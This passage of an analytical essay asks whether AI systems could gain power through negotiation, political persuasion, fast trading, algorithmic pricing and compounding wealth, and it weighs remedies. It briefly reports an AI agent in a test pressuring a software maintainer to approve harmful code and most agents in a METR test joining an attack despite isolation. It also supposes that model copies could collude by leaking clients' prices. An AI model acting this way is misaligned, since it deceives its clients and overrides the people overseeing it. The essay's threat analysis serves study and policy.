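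An AI system in coalition talks might therefore start with a handicap unrelated to its skill, as Grace's argument about trust would suggest. The experiment can't show whether a real AI system could overcome this by being unusually reliable or making better proposals. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports mixed results elsewhere, with some studies finding that people negotiate with AI much as they do with each other and others finding important differences.

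In the MIT competition, 259 people also negotiated against the competitors' agents, 1,550 times in total. That is only about six negotiations per agent, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needed at least 100 per agent. Their 2025 paper reports that people's impressions of the agents broadly matched other agents' impressions, but it does not report who got the better terms.

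Companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers (MIT Sloan, 2026). Walmart introduced software from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate contracts that its staff couldn't have handled individually. Without the software, such contracts usually wouldn't be negotiated at all, so even large savings would be evidence that handling more negotiations is an advantage, not that the software bargains better than a person.

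Liang and Xu cite an experiment closer to a fair match, in which Chen and Huang (2026) had people play retailers and language models play their suppliers. The models behaved like human suppliers in many ways, but their results became stable only with explicit guidance on the minimum profit to accept.

### How to test learning speed

These experiments measure how skilled different bargainers are at one moment, whereas the disagreement between the five views is about what happens when one side improves faster. If two bargainers each improve at a steady rate, the gap between them after t rounds is

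g(t) = g₀ + (b₁ − b₂)t,

where g₀ is the gap at the start and b₁ and b₂ are the two rates of improvement. Project Deal measured a gap between two finished models. Opus could keep a lead of $2.68 forever without ever learning faster than Haiku, and an agent that learned quickly could start out level with its opponent.

The models in these experiments also date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may be different now. Testing newer models would update the skill measurements but wouldn't show the effect of learning speed. Vaccaro and colleagues call for experiments on repeated negotiations in which agents remember earlier ones. To isolate learning speed, such an experiment would need agents that start out equal and differ only in how quickly they learn.

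Suppose people and AI agents negotiate in fixed pairs, 20 times per pair. The contract could come from the kind of business-school exercise used in *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI negotiators. As in the chip game, the researchers would tell each side what every term was worth to it, which would let the researchers calculate the surplus and each side's share. They would also pay people according to their results.

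Every agent would begin with the same model and instructions. One group would never change. Each agent in a second group would update after every round from its own records, either by rewriting its notes or by being retrained. A third group would update just as often from the pooled records of many copies. Half of the people facing each group would have an AI adviser that updated on the same schedule as the second group. All agents would get the same amount of time to think, because otherwise the researchers might mistake thinking speed for learning speed.

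The important result would be how the agents' share of the surplus changed over time. Agents that never updated would probably get a smaller share as people learned their habits, and the rate of decline would show how fast people learn. The effect of updating would be the difference between this trend and the trend for agents that updated.

The experiment wouldn't have to be enormous. Assume, as in the earlier example of the 10,000 negotiators, that an agent's share varies from one negotiation to the next with a standard deviation of 20 points. Over 20 rounds, the standard error of one pair's trend is

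20 / √(20 × (20² − 1)/12) ≈ 0.78 points a round.

With n pairs in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 0.78 × √(2/n). If updating gains an agent 5 points over the whole experiment, or 0.25 a round, that gain would be twice the standard error with about 77 pairs per group. With about 150 pairs per group, the researchers would detect it roughly four times in five. They would need more pairs if some people learned much faster than others. Godazgar and colleagues recruited over 2,000 people for a ten-round game, so samples of this size are realistic.

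If 150 agents share one memory, a single misleading lesson affects all of them, so their results no longer count as 150 separate tests. The researchers would have to divide the agents into many smaller groups, each with its own memory. To save money, they could run most of the negotiations between AI agents and use a smaller human sample to correct for differences between AI and human negotiators. *Personality engineering with AI agents* recommends this method for negotiation research in general.

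A few changes to the design would test the five views against each other.

| Change | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Pool the records of 1, 10 or 100 copies | Whether more copies bring faster gains |
| Let people choose between an AI partner and a human one | Whether skill makes up for a lack of trust |
| Reveal what each contract was worth only ten rounds later | Whether slow feedback removes the advantage |
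| Pair agents with a partner who always demands 60 per cent | Whether quick learners give in sooner |
| Let either side reopen old contracts | Whether people avoid long contracts with a partner that is improving |

If the stubborn partner never changes his offer, accepting 40 per cent is the agent's best reply, so an agent that learns to accept it isn't making a mistake. The researchers could repeat the test with a partner who gives in after five refusals. An agent that adapts only to the latest result would still settle for 40 per cent, while one that had learned from other negotiations might hold out.

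Twenty rounds may also be too few to show where the gains stop. At 0.25 percentage points a round, an agent that started with half of the surplus would need 200 rounds to take all of it, and its gains would almost certainly slow before then. An agent that levelled off at 55 per cent would be a good investment for its owner, but its partners would still get 45 per cent, down from 50.

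## What persuasion experiments show about political influence

Persuasion can bring political power that haggling can't, because a party that wins over voters enters coalition talks with a better fallback. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest." They think chance decides so much in both tasks that trained people already do nearly as well as anyone could.

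Narayanan and Kapoor limited their prediction to persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They complained that earlier tests of AI persuasion required people to give up little or nothing. In some, people only reported whether they believed a claim. In others, they were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. Neither kind of test shows whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. They also admitted that their prediction was imprecise, because they hadn't settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

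### Debate champions and canvassers

Most earlier experiments compared AI with ordinary people recruited online. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with experts, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated it again. Participants didn't know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

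All 56 expert debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

The AI models moved opinions by about 12.9 points on average, more than any group of people did.

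| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved opinions | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to Claude, and donors gave larger amounts on average.

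These effects had mostly worn off by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. When the donors got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

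The experiments don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they worded it, because agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice and giving away part of £1 requires less than the £20 test they had already dismissed. The results count more against their reasoning. If trained people were already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, AI models shouldn't have moved opinions one and a half times as far as debate champions did.

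The prediction also covers only a small part of politics. Parties seldom ask people to vote against what they see as their own interests. They compete to tell voters what those interests are, so AI could decide elections without proving the prediction wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case closer to the prediction's wording, in which an AI agent under test pressured a real software maintainer to approve harmful code and the maintainer refused.

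### What makes a model persuasive

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI models wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at roughly the debaters' pace and length. They compared these models with 43 of the debaters, who had come back for eight hours of coaching. A coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and showed them what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

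The difference between the two sides was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). At full speed, the models beat the same coached debaters by 4.1 points. Coaching had raised the debaters' effect by only about 1 point, which could be chance, although the coached debaters made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation than before.

The extra speed seems to let the models make more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with AI and some with people, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. This is only a correlation, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why it holds. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long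 list as a sign of a strong case.

So AI won mainly by thinking and writing faster, and the experiments provide little evidence about learning speed. Campaign workers could gain much of this advantage by pasting in prepared answers or letting a model draft them. In the experiments, the researchers had disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations.

An earlier set of experiments comes closer to testing learning. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They then trained more persuasive models on the records of these conversations, much as the company with 10,000 negotiators would use its records of deals.

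One method trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The other method used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for two openly available models. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model from 2024. The method added only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much.

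Training on tens of thousands of recorded conversations helped weak persuaders catch up but barely improved strong ones. This result comes from one 2025 training method, and a better one might get more out of the same records. Persuasiveness also rose slowly with model size. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, a smaller difference than the gap between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different later training.

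Tailoring the conversation to the individual helped even less, adding 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, using participants' opinions, their reasons for holding them, and details such as age and party. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear gain from interaction either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

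Models moved opinions by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw people out with sympathetic questions, worked less well than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But David Rand, one of the paper's senior authors, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

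In those later experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up. Voters are unlikely to punish a party for errors they don't notice, so a party that cares about the truth would have to check its own model. The other safeguard is a rival with an incentive to point out the errors.

### From an opinion to a vote

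Moving someone 12.9 points on an opinion scale may not change how they vote. A voter who goes from 20 to about 33 still disagrees with the policy, and one who comes to agree with it may still support a party that opposes it.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change people's views of candidates instead of policies. They randomly assigned people to chat with an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video adverts typically do. They even moved Kamala Harris supporters towards Donald Trump and Trump supporters towards Harris, so party loyalty protects people from persuasion less than many assumed. Rand, who worked on the study, told Scientific American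 that the results go against the prevailing view that people hardly ever change their minds about politics.

About a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of the trials. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made inaccurate claims more often. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary warning that such errors can appear even when a model is told to be truthful. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real campaign.

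The first problem for a real campaign would be getting voters' attention. The researchers paid their participants, but a party has to find voters willing to spend 14 minutes arguing with its software. Suppose 50,000 people vote in a constituency, the party's AI completes a conversation with 4 per cent of them, or 2,000 people, and each hundred conversations bring the party a net 5 votes. The party then gains 100 votes, or 0.2 per cent of the total. If all 100 come from its main rival, the party's margin over that rival improves by 200 votes.

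The rival can respond in kind. If e is the effect of a conversation in percentage points, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of voters that the party and its rival reach, the party's net gain is roughly

e × (r₁ − r₂).

If e is 5 points and only the party uses AI, the gain is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points. If the rival uses the same tool and reaches 2 per cent of voters, the gain halves to 0.1 points, or 50 votes. If the rival also reaches 4 per cent, the gain disappears. Even a rival with only human canvassers would cancel about half of the gain by reaching as many voters as the party, provided its canvassers did as well relative to AI as those in the experiment.

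But human canvassers would struggle to match AI's reach. Two thousand conversations of 14 minutes take 467 hours, or nearly 12 weeks of full-time work for one canvasser, while software could hold them all in one evening if the voters agreed to talk. Conversations held five to ten months before the election would leave the party with about 14 extra votes instead of 100 if their effect on votes fades as the effect on opinions did in the follow-up survey.

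Parties also win by getting their existing supporters to act, and persuading people to act requires different methods. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

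The models that changed the most opinions did not collect the most petition signatures, and the correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and method was only 0.05. Instructing models to supply information was the most effective method for changing opinions but the least effective for gaining signatures. Combining all the methods, including helping people plan when they would act and asking for small commitments first, raised signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did.

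This may make AI more useful for raising turnout than for winning converts. But signing a petition at the end of a survey is much easier than going out to vote, so the 19.7 points aren't an estimate of the effect on turnout. A voter who switches from the main rival also adds two votes to a party's lead, compared with one for an extra supporter at the polls. In the constituency of 50,000, the party would have to raise turnout by 10 points among 2,000 supporters to match the lead it gained from 100 switchers.

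The choice of method made fairly little difference to how many people signed, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle is getting people to engage at all. A party with a large membership, a popular newspaper on its side or a well-known leader has an advantage in getting that engagement, which a more persuasive model can't easily replace.

### Seats, coalitions and legitimacy

Votes bring power only through seats and alliances. In a parliament of 150 seats with proportional representation, a gain of 0.2 percentage points of the vote is worth 0.3 of a seat. That usually changes nothing, but occasionally it would bring the seat that decides which parties can form a majority.

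Persuading the other parties' leaders directly would be a shorter route, but the experiments are weak evidence of whether it would work. Participants were strangers who typed to each other once. Coalition negotiators meet face to face, often know each other well and can ask their own advisers to check a claim overnight. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced negotiators and politicians might do better than the debaters and canvassers they tested, and that AI may not outperform persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A negotiator who is won over must also persuade her party to accept the deal, and its members weren't part of the conversation.

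When every party can use the same model, the company that supplies it may gain the most, because it can decide which positions the model will produce arguments for and how persuasive they will be. If the model's arguments were half as effective for one of two parties with equal reach, the other would keep a net gain of 0.1 points in the example, although both had paid for the same service. Smaller campaigns might also benefit, because an inexpensive, persuasive model is worth more to a local charity than to a party that already employs hundreds of canvassers.

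To win office itself, an AI system would need voters to accept it as a ruler, and the few candidacies of this kind have done badly. *Synthetic political actors* lists several in which a person stood on behalf of an AI system. "AI Mayor" came 17th of 56 in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, with 2,761 votes. "AI Steve", a British parliamentary candidate, came last of eight with 179 votes. VIC, which ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, got 327.

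The engineer Takahiro Anno, who ran as himself and used AI in his campaign, did much better in the same Tokyo election, finishing fifth with 154,638 votes. Team Mirai, the party that grew out of his campaign, won 11 seats in Japan's House of Representatives in 2026 with 3.8 million votes. The comparison suggests that voters will support people who use AI more readily than an AI system with a human stand-in. It is not a fair test, though, because candidates without an established party or much money usually lose, whether human or AI. An AI candidate with a major party's nomination would be a fairer test.

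## Whether small advantages add up to control

An AI system that voters would never elect might still gain control by gradually acquiring most of the economy. Whether it could depends on how much faster its wealth grows than everyone else's, and for how long.

Suppose two parties start with equal wealth. If one grows at a rate of g a year and the other at h, then after t years the first holds a share of

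1 / (1 + ((1 + h)/(1 + g))^t).

If two parties start equal and one grows at 6 per cent a year while the other grows at 5, the faster one holds about 62 per cent of their combined total after 50 years and takes 232 years to reach 90 per cent. If it grows at 15 per cent instead, it holds about 99 per cent after 50 years and reaches 90 per cent in about 24.

A better price on one deal raises a party's share of wealth only once. Suppose two parties each have 100 million and grow at 5 per cent a year. If one makes an extra 10 million on a single deal, it holds 52.4 per cent of their combined wealth, and in 50 years it will still hold 52.4 per cent. If it instead makes an extra 1 million every year by negotiating well, its share rises slowly but never passes 54.5 per cent. For the share to keep rising without such a limit, the yearly gain has to grow with the party's wealth. A negotiating program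 that earns its owner an extra 1 per cent of their wealth each year turns 5 per cent growth into 6, but only if the owner keeps finding more deals, or larger ones, to use it on.

The advantage in growth also has to last. If rivals close a ten-point gap in growth after five years, the leader ends up with a 61 per cent share, about the same as a one-point gap produces over 50 years. So a fast learner may never get far ahead if its rivals can soon rent the same model.

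### Races on the stock exchange

In financial markets, for example, software and people have the same right to trade, but software is much faster. People on trading floors handled most financial trades in the 1990s and early 2000s, according to *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Software has since taken over nearly all of that work, and trading has become cheaper.

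The fastest firms also profit from latency arbitrage, which takes speed and very little judgment. For example, a firm might offer, at $100 each, shares in a fund that tracks the American stock market. The price of a related contract in Chicago then jumps, making each share worth $100.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while others rush to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so the fastest buyer gets the shares at $100 if its order arrives before the cancellation.

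Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the race for speed on the design of the exchanges. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and had the same equipment, the exchange would still process one message first, and its sender would make a profit. Firms therefore spend heavily on microwave links, undersea cables and space close to the exchange's computers. Anyone who posts an offer has to charge slightly more to cover losses from the races they will lose, so the winners' profits raise the cost of trading.

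Their remedy was the frequent batch auction, in which an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them all at a single price. In the example, the seller would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the firms that wanted its shares would have to outbid one another, which would push the price to about $100.02. A 10-microsecond (millionths of a second) lead would matter only for news that arrived in the last 10 of the 100,000 microseconds before each auction, or about one time in 10,000.

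Ordinary market data leaves out failed orders, so for years nobody could see which traders had lost a race to act first or how much money was at stake. Lobbyists dismissed the problem as a myth, while critics said the market was rigged. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel.

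| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 share | 537 |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | About 22% |
| Value of an average race | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Estimated value of all such races in the world's share markets | About $5 billion a year |

Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, but the races cost everyone else only about half a basis point, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. That still matters to large investors, because Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make trading 17 per cent cheaper.

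Speed was very profitable here but didn't bring control, largely because a firm's growth doesn't increase the prize for winning a race. Each race is worth only the gap between the old price and the new one, so a firm that doubled its speed would win more races but earn no more from each. Total profits closely followed trading volume, which a firm's wealth can't raise much. The top firms also mostly raced each other, and the top six accounted for 87 per cent of lost races. About 4 per cent of the time, the exchange's random delays gave the win to a message that had arrived second.

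These races are poor evidence about general skill, though, because every firm already knows what to do and competes on reaction time instead of on how fast it learns. A more generally capable system could move to another market once it had exhausted the profits in this one. It could also try to influence the people who write the exchange's rules. Even the current winners have an incentive to do that, since billions of dollars a year depend on the rules staying as they are.

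### Shops that change prices every hour

Speed brings a different kind of advantage in online shopping. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) tracked the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers that sell them. Two could change a price within the hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10 per cent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 per cent more. The retailers may differ in other ways that affect prices, such as delivery or reputation, but the fast ones did respond quickly whenever a slow one changed its prices.

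An invented example shows why a slow shop might charge more. Suppose two shops sell similar medicines and get their stock free. Each shop's daily sales are

28 − 3 × its own price + 2 × the other shop's price.

If the two shops set prices at the same time, each does best at £7 and earns £147. If one shop can instead reprice instantly while the other must keep its price all week, the slow shop knows that the fast one will respond to any price cut at once, so a cut would win few customers. The slow shop does better to charge £8, and the fast shop's best reply is £7.33. Both earn more than before, the fast shop gains more than the slow one, and customers pay higher prices.

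Brown and MacKay built a model of this kind and fitted it to the five retailers. In the model, average prices were 5 per cent higher and profits 10 per cent higher than if all five had set prices simultaneously, and the benefit to consumers was 4 per cent lower.

In their newer *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) have the fast seller commit to a pricing rule that it rarely changes and that includes a threat. In the example, the fast shop could charge £13.48 as long as the slow shop charges £15, and otherwise switch at once to whatever price suits the fast shop best. The slow shop can earn £149 by defying the threat, so the fast shop only has to leave it £149 and can keep the rest of the profit.

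| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | £7.00 | £7.00 | £147 | £147 |
| Fast shop replies instantly | £8.00 | £7.33 | £149 | £161 |
| Fast shop also commits to a threat | £15.00 | £13.48 | £149 | £237 |
| The two shops form a cartel | £14.00 | £14.00 | £196 | £196 |

The fast shop does better by threatening its rival than by forming a cartel with it. These figures are for a shop that reacts instantly and never changes its rule, so they show the most that speed and commitment could achieve.

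The threat can work even if the slow seller doesn't know about it. The seller might try small price changes and keep those that raise its profit. Each time it cuts its price, the algorithm cuts too, so the seller gains few customers and concludes that its customers don't care much about price. In simulations, Brown and MacKay found that a seller that learned this way soon ended up at the coerced price. This fits the theory that a committed player can exploit one who keeps adapting. A seller that learned faster would presumably reach that price sooner.

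Fast repricing can also be worthless. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon booksellers who priced the same book off each other. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $20 million in 52 rounds. The actual book, which was about flies, reached nearly $24 million. The rising price could have made the sellers richer only if someone had bought the book.

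Even a well-designed pricing algorithm has limits, because customers can buy less or shop elsewhere, and a slow seller can buy the same software. Buying the software would protect the slow seller more than its customers, because Brown and MacKay found in earlier work that when all sellers use fast algorithms, quite simple rules can keep prices as high as a cartel would, without any agreement between the sellers.

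### How ordinary competition could add up

Patel expects automated firms to beat other firms in ordinary competition, although he doubts that one brilliant AI system could outthink everyone. An automated firm could copy its best manager, let the copies make decisions overnight and spend the profits on more copies. If that raised its growth from 5 per cent a year to 15 per cent and kept it there, the firm would not need to outsmart anyone to own nearly everything within 50 years.

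A firm that grew quickly by automating probably couldn't keep up that pace. Once it had most of its market, it could grow only about as fast as that market unless it moved into new ones, and its rivals would automate too. Competition between automated firms might then leave none of them dominant. A more worrying argument starts from the fact that the people these firms no longer employed would still have lost their wages.

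In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A company has to please customers, who can pay because other companies need their labour.

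If AI takes over the work, that link weakens. Firms that keep close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Workers stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes the firms need AI even more. A state that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also think that changes in one sphere would affect others, since companies that gain from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of automation. The owners of the fastest trading firms are a small existing example, since they have an interest in keeping the exchanges as they are.

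Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, but growth at different rates can lead to both. In the example of 15 per cent growth against 5, the slower-growing party holds only 1 per cent of all wealth after 50 years, though it is more than 11 times as rich as when it started. If everything it wanted could be produced in larger quantities, it would be comfortable but have almost no influence. But nobody can produce much more land, so if both parties spend the same fraction of their wealth on it, the slower-growing party's share of land falls from half to about 1 per cent. People could become richer on paper and still be unable to afford a home or enough energy.

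*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes a legal form for corporations run by AI systems and considers the objection that such corporations would speed up gradual disempowerment. It replies that AI will become more important to the economy anyway, and that governments can tax the corporations' profits and distribute the revenue, especially to people who lose their jobs. A high tax might discourage AI systems less than it discourages people, who can choose leisure instead. Humans would also keep the right to vote and to regulate AI.

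Kulveit and colleagues expect these same powers to weaken. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a more formal reason for doubt. In its model, an AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as it stops depending on them. Mutual benefit protects people only while the AI's dependence on them, plus what a conflict would cost it, exceeds the share of resources they need. For example, suppose people need 10 per cent of all resources. If the AI would lose 6 per cent by doing without human work and 5 per cent in a conflict, the total of 11 per cent is enough to protect them. If robots then halve the loss from doing without human work, the total falls to 8 per cent, which is too little. Economic growth doesn't protect people by itself, because it gives an AI that is indifferent to them no new reason to provide for them.

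This result is strong because the model assumes that the AI doesn't care about people. Owners and voters have some influence over whether it does while they still control how developers build these systems, but the model can't show how well they will use that influence.

The best objection to gradual disempowerment is that it neglects how the people losing out would react. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. Their account leaves out strikes, protest movements and elections won on a promise to stop automation, although people have resisted new technologies before. People also act on what they expect. Even a sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a political upheaval before the AI exists.

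Jedlička is right that a smooth decline with nobody objecting is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise, but they answer mainly by listing pressures in the other direction. Still, strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so people have fewer effective ways to resist after automation than before it. They also have less time to resist than the word "gradual" suggests. If one party's wealth grows by 6 per cent a year and the other's by 5, the faster-growing party takes 43 years to go from half of all wealth to 60 per cent. At 15 per cent against 5, it takes four and a half years, about one parliamentary term.

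### When AI's gain is a human loss

A growing share of wealth is a sign of growing power, but it alone doesn't tell us what people lose. Bales describes three kinds of loss: domination, when AI systems illegitimately control what people do; incapacitation, when people can no longer build good lives for themselves; and disenfranchisement, when humanity loses its say in the direction of civilisation.

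Domination seems to require an AI system of moderate strength. A weak one couldn't control people, while a very strong one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. Bales calls this middle range the "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure that it exists. If AI progresses steadily, systems may have to pass through it. But any system strong enough to control people might already be too strong to have much reason to.

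Even within that range, trade may work better for the AI than force. If it used force, its victims could retaliate with their own AI systems or ally with rival ones. An AI employer that pays well might leave people freer than before. But Bales also sees potential harm in trade, since critics accuse both the World Bank and China's Belt and Road programme of using economic ties to control weaker countries.

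AI systems could leave people unable to live well just by taking the resources they need, even if no system's goals involved people. Bales thinks this depends on how much the systems' goals require. A system asked for advice on a single share purchase has no use for a country's farmland, but one told to make as much money as possible, with no end date, could always use more resources. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, but notes that many systems with modest aims could together strip an area bare, as locusts do. Competing automated firms are closer to that description than to a single ambitious machine.

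People could suffer the remaining kind of loss, disenfranchisement, while living comfortably. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The party that is 11 times richer but owns 1 per cent of everything is in much the same position. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Whether that would be enough depends on what they care about. In a country where AI systems make most of the decisions, someone could still have a secure home and a good school but couldn't take part in governing.

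### Copies with different clients

All these arguments change if "the AI" is really many separate agents. Suppose 1,000 AI-run firms each own 0.05 per cent of an economy. Together they own half of it, and they can set terms for everyone else if they act as one. But if they compete, their combined share matters little, because no single firm can set terms for anyone.

Copies of one model may find it easier to act together than human firms do. They reason alike, so each can predict fairly well what the others will do, and they can exchange information quickly. But copies that represent a buyer and a seller have conflicting instructions about price. As long as they follow those instructions, the gains go to their clients and not to a bloc of copies. Bales adds that cooperation among AI systems depends on whether they have better ways of making deals with one another than with humans, and on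 whether humans have something to offer them as allies.

METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined an attack on another company during a test in July 2026, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Conflicting instructions might have divided such a group, but clients can't count on that when copies of the same model negotiate for both sides. One copy could tell the other its client's lowest acceptable price, and both clients would see only an unusually quick agreement. Clients can lower the risk by using models from different developers, or by blocking all communication between the agents except the offers themselves.

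Copies of an AI can have a joint effect without communicating. If every landlord in a city used the same pricing program, rents could rise together even though each copy served only its own client.

### Keeping an advantage small

Giving both sides equally capable agents stops either from out-haggling the other in a single sale, like that of the machine. But people won't seek a better agent unless they know they need one, and in Project Deal those with the weaker agent hardly noticed what they were losing. A law could require any company that negotiates through AI to offer its customers an agent of similar quality, preferably from another supplier.

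Equal negotiating skill doesn't change what each side can fall back on if talks fail, so this remedy works best early, before one side owns much more than the other. It also has to include everyone affected. For example, two shops with equally good pricing software can both do well at their customers' expense, unless the customers have software that compares prices and can delay purchases.

Rules that slow decisions down directly reduce the advantage of speed. Batch auctions would keep automated trading but remove most of the reward for being a few microseconds ahead. If the two shops in the example had to set their prices at the same time and keep them for a day, prices would return to £7. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue for regulating when and how firms set prices, because competition law is aimed at collusion and these sellers don't collude. But shops would also respond more slowly to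 real changes in demand.

Such a rule needs to slow every seller equally. In a study cited by Brown and MacKay, Byrne and colleagues found that unequal speeds raised prices after a legal settlement left one petrol retailer unable to react quickly to its rivals' prices. Regulators also can't leave the matter to online marketplaces, which decide how often their sellers may change prices. Brown and MacKay show that a marketplace that puts its sellers' profits first has reason to let some of them be faster than others.

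A waiting period could help in negotiations too. If neither side may accept or withdraw an offer for 48 hours, the slower side has time to consult its advisers. This deals with differences in thinking speed, but an agent that has learned more from past negotiations will still know more afterward.

With the right records, auditors can find an advantage that its victims don't notice. The study of the London exchange was possible only because the British financial regulator used its legal powers to demand the data, and the study depended on the failed messages in it. An auditor of AI negotiators would similarly need records of refused offers and abandoned talks, as well as the signed contracts. The auditor would also have to work quickly. Aquilina and colleagues published their study of 2015 trading in 2021, and an agent that retrains every night could have changed about 2,000 times in between.

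Of these measures, only limits on ownership act directly on compounding. If the faster party's wealth grows at 6 per cent a year and the slower party's at 5, a yearly levy of 0.9 per cent on the faster party's wealth is enough to keep their shares of the combined wealth constant. If the faster party grows at 15 per cent instead, the levy has to be 8.7 per cent, and automated firms might leave a country that imposed it alone. An owner could also escape a cap by dividing its property among 1,000 copies of itself, so the law would have to treat copies under common control as one owner. Auditors would then need to find out which copies act together.

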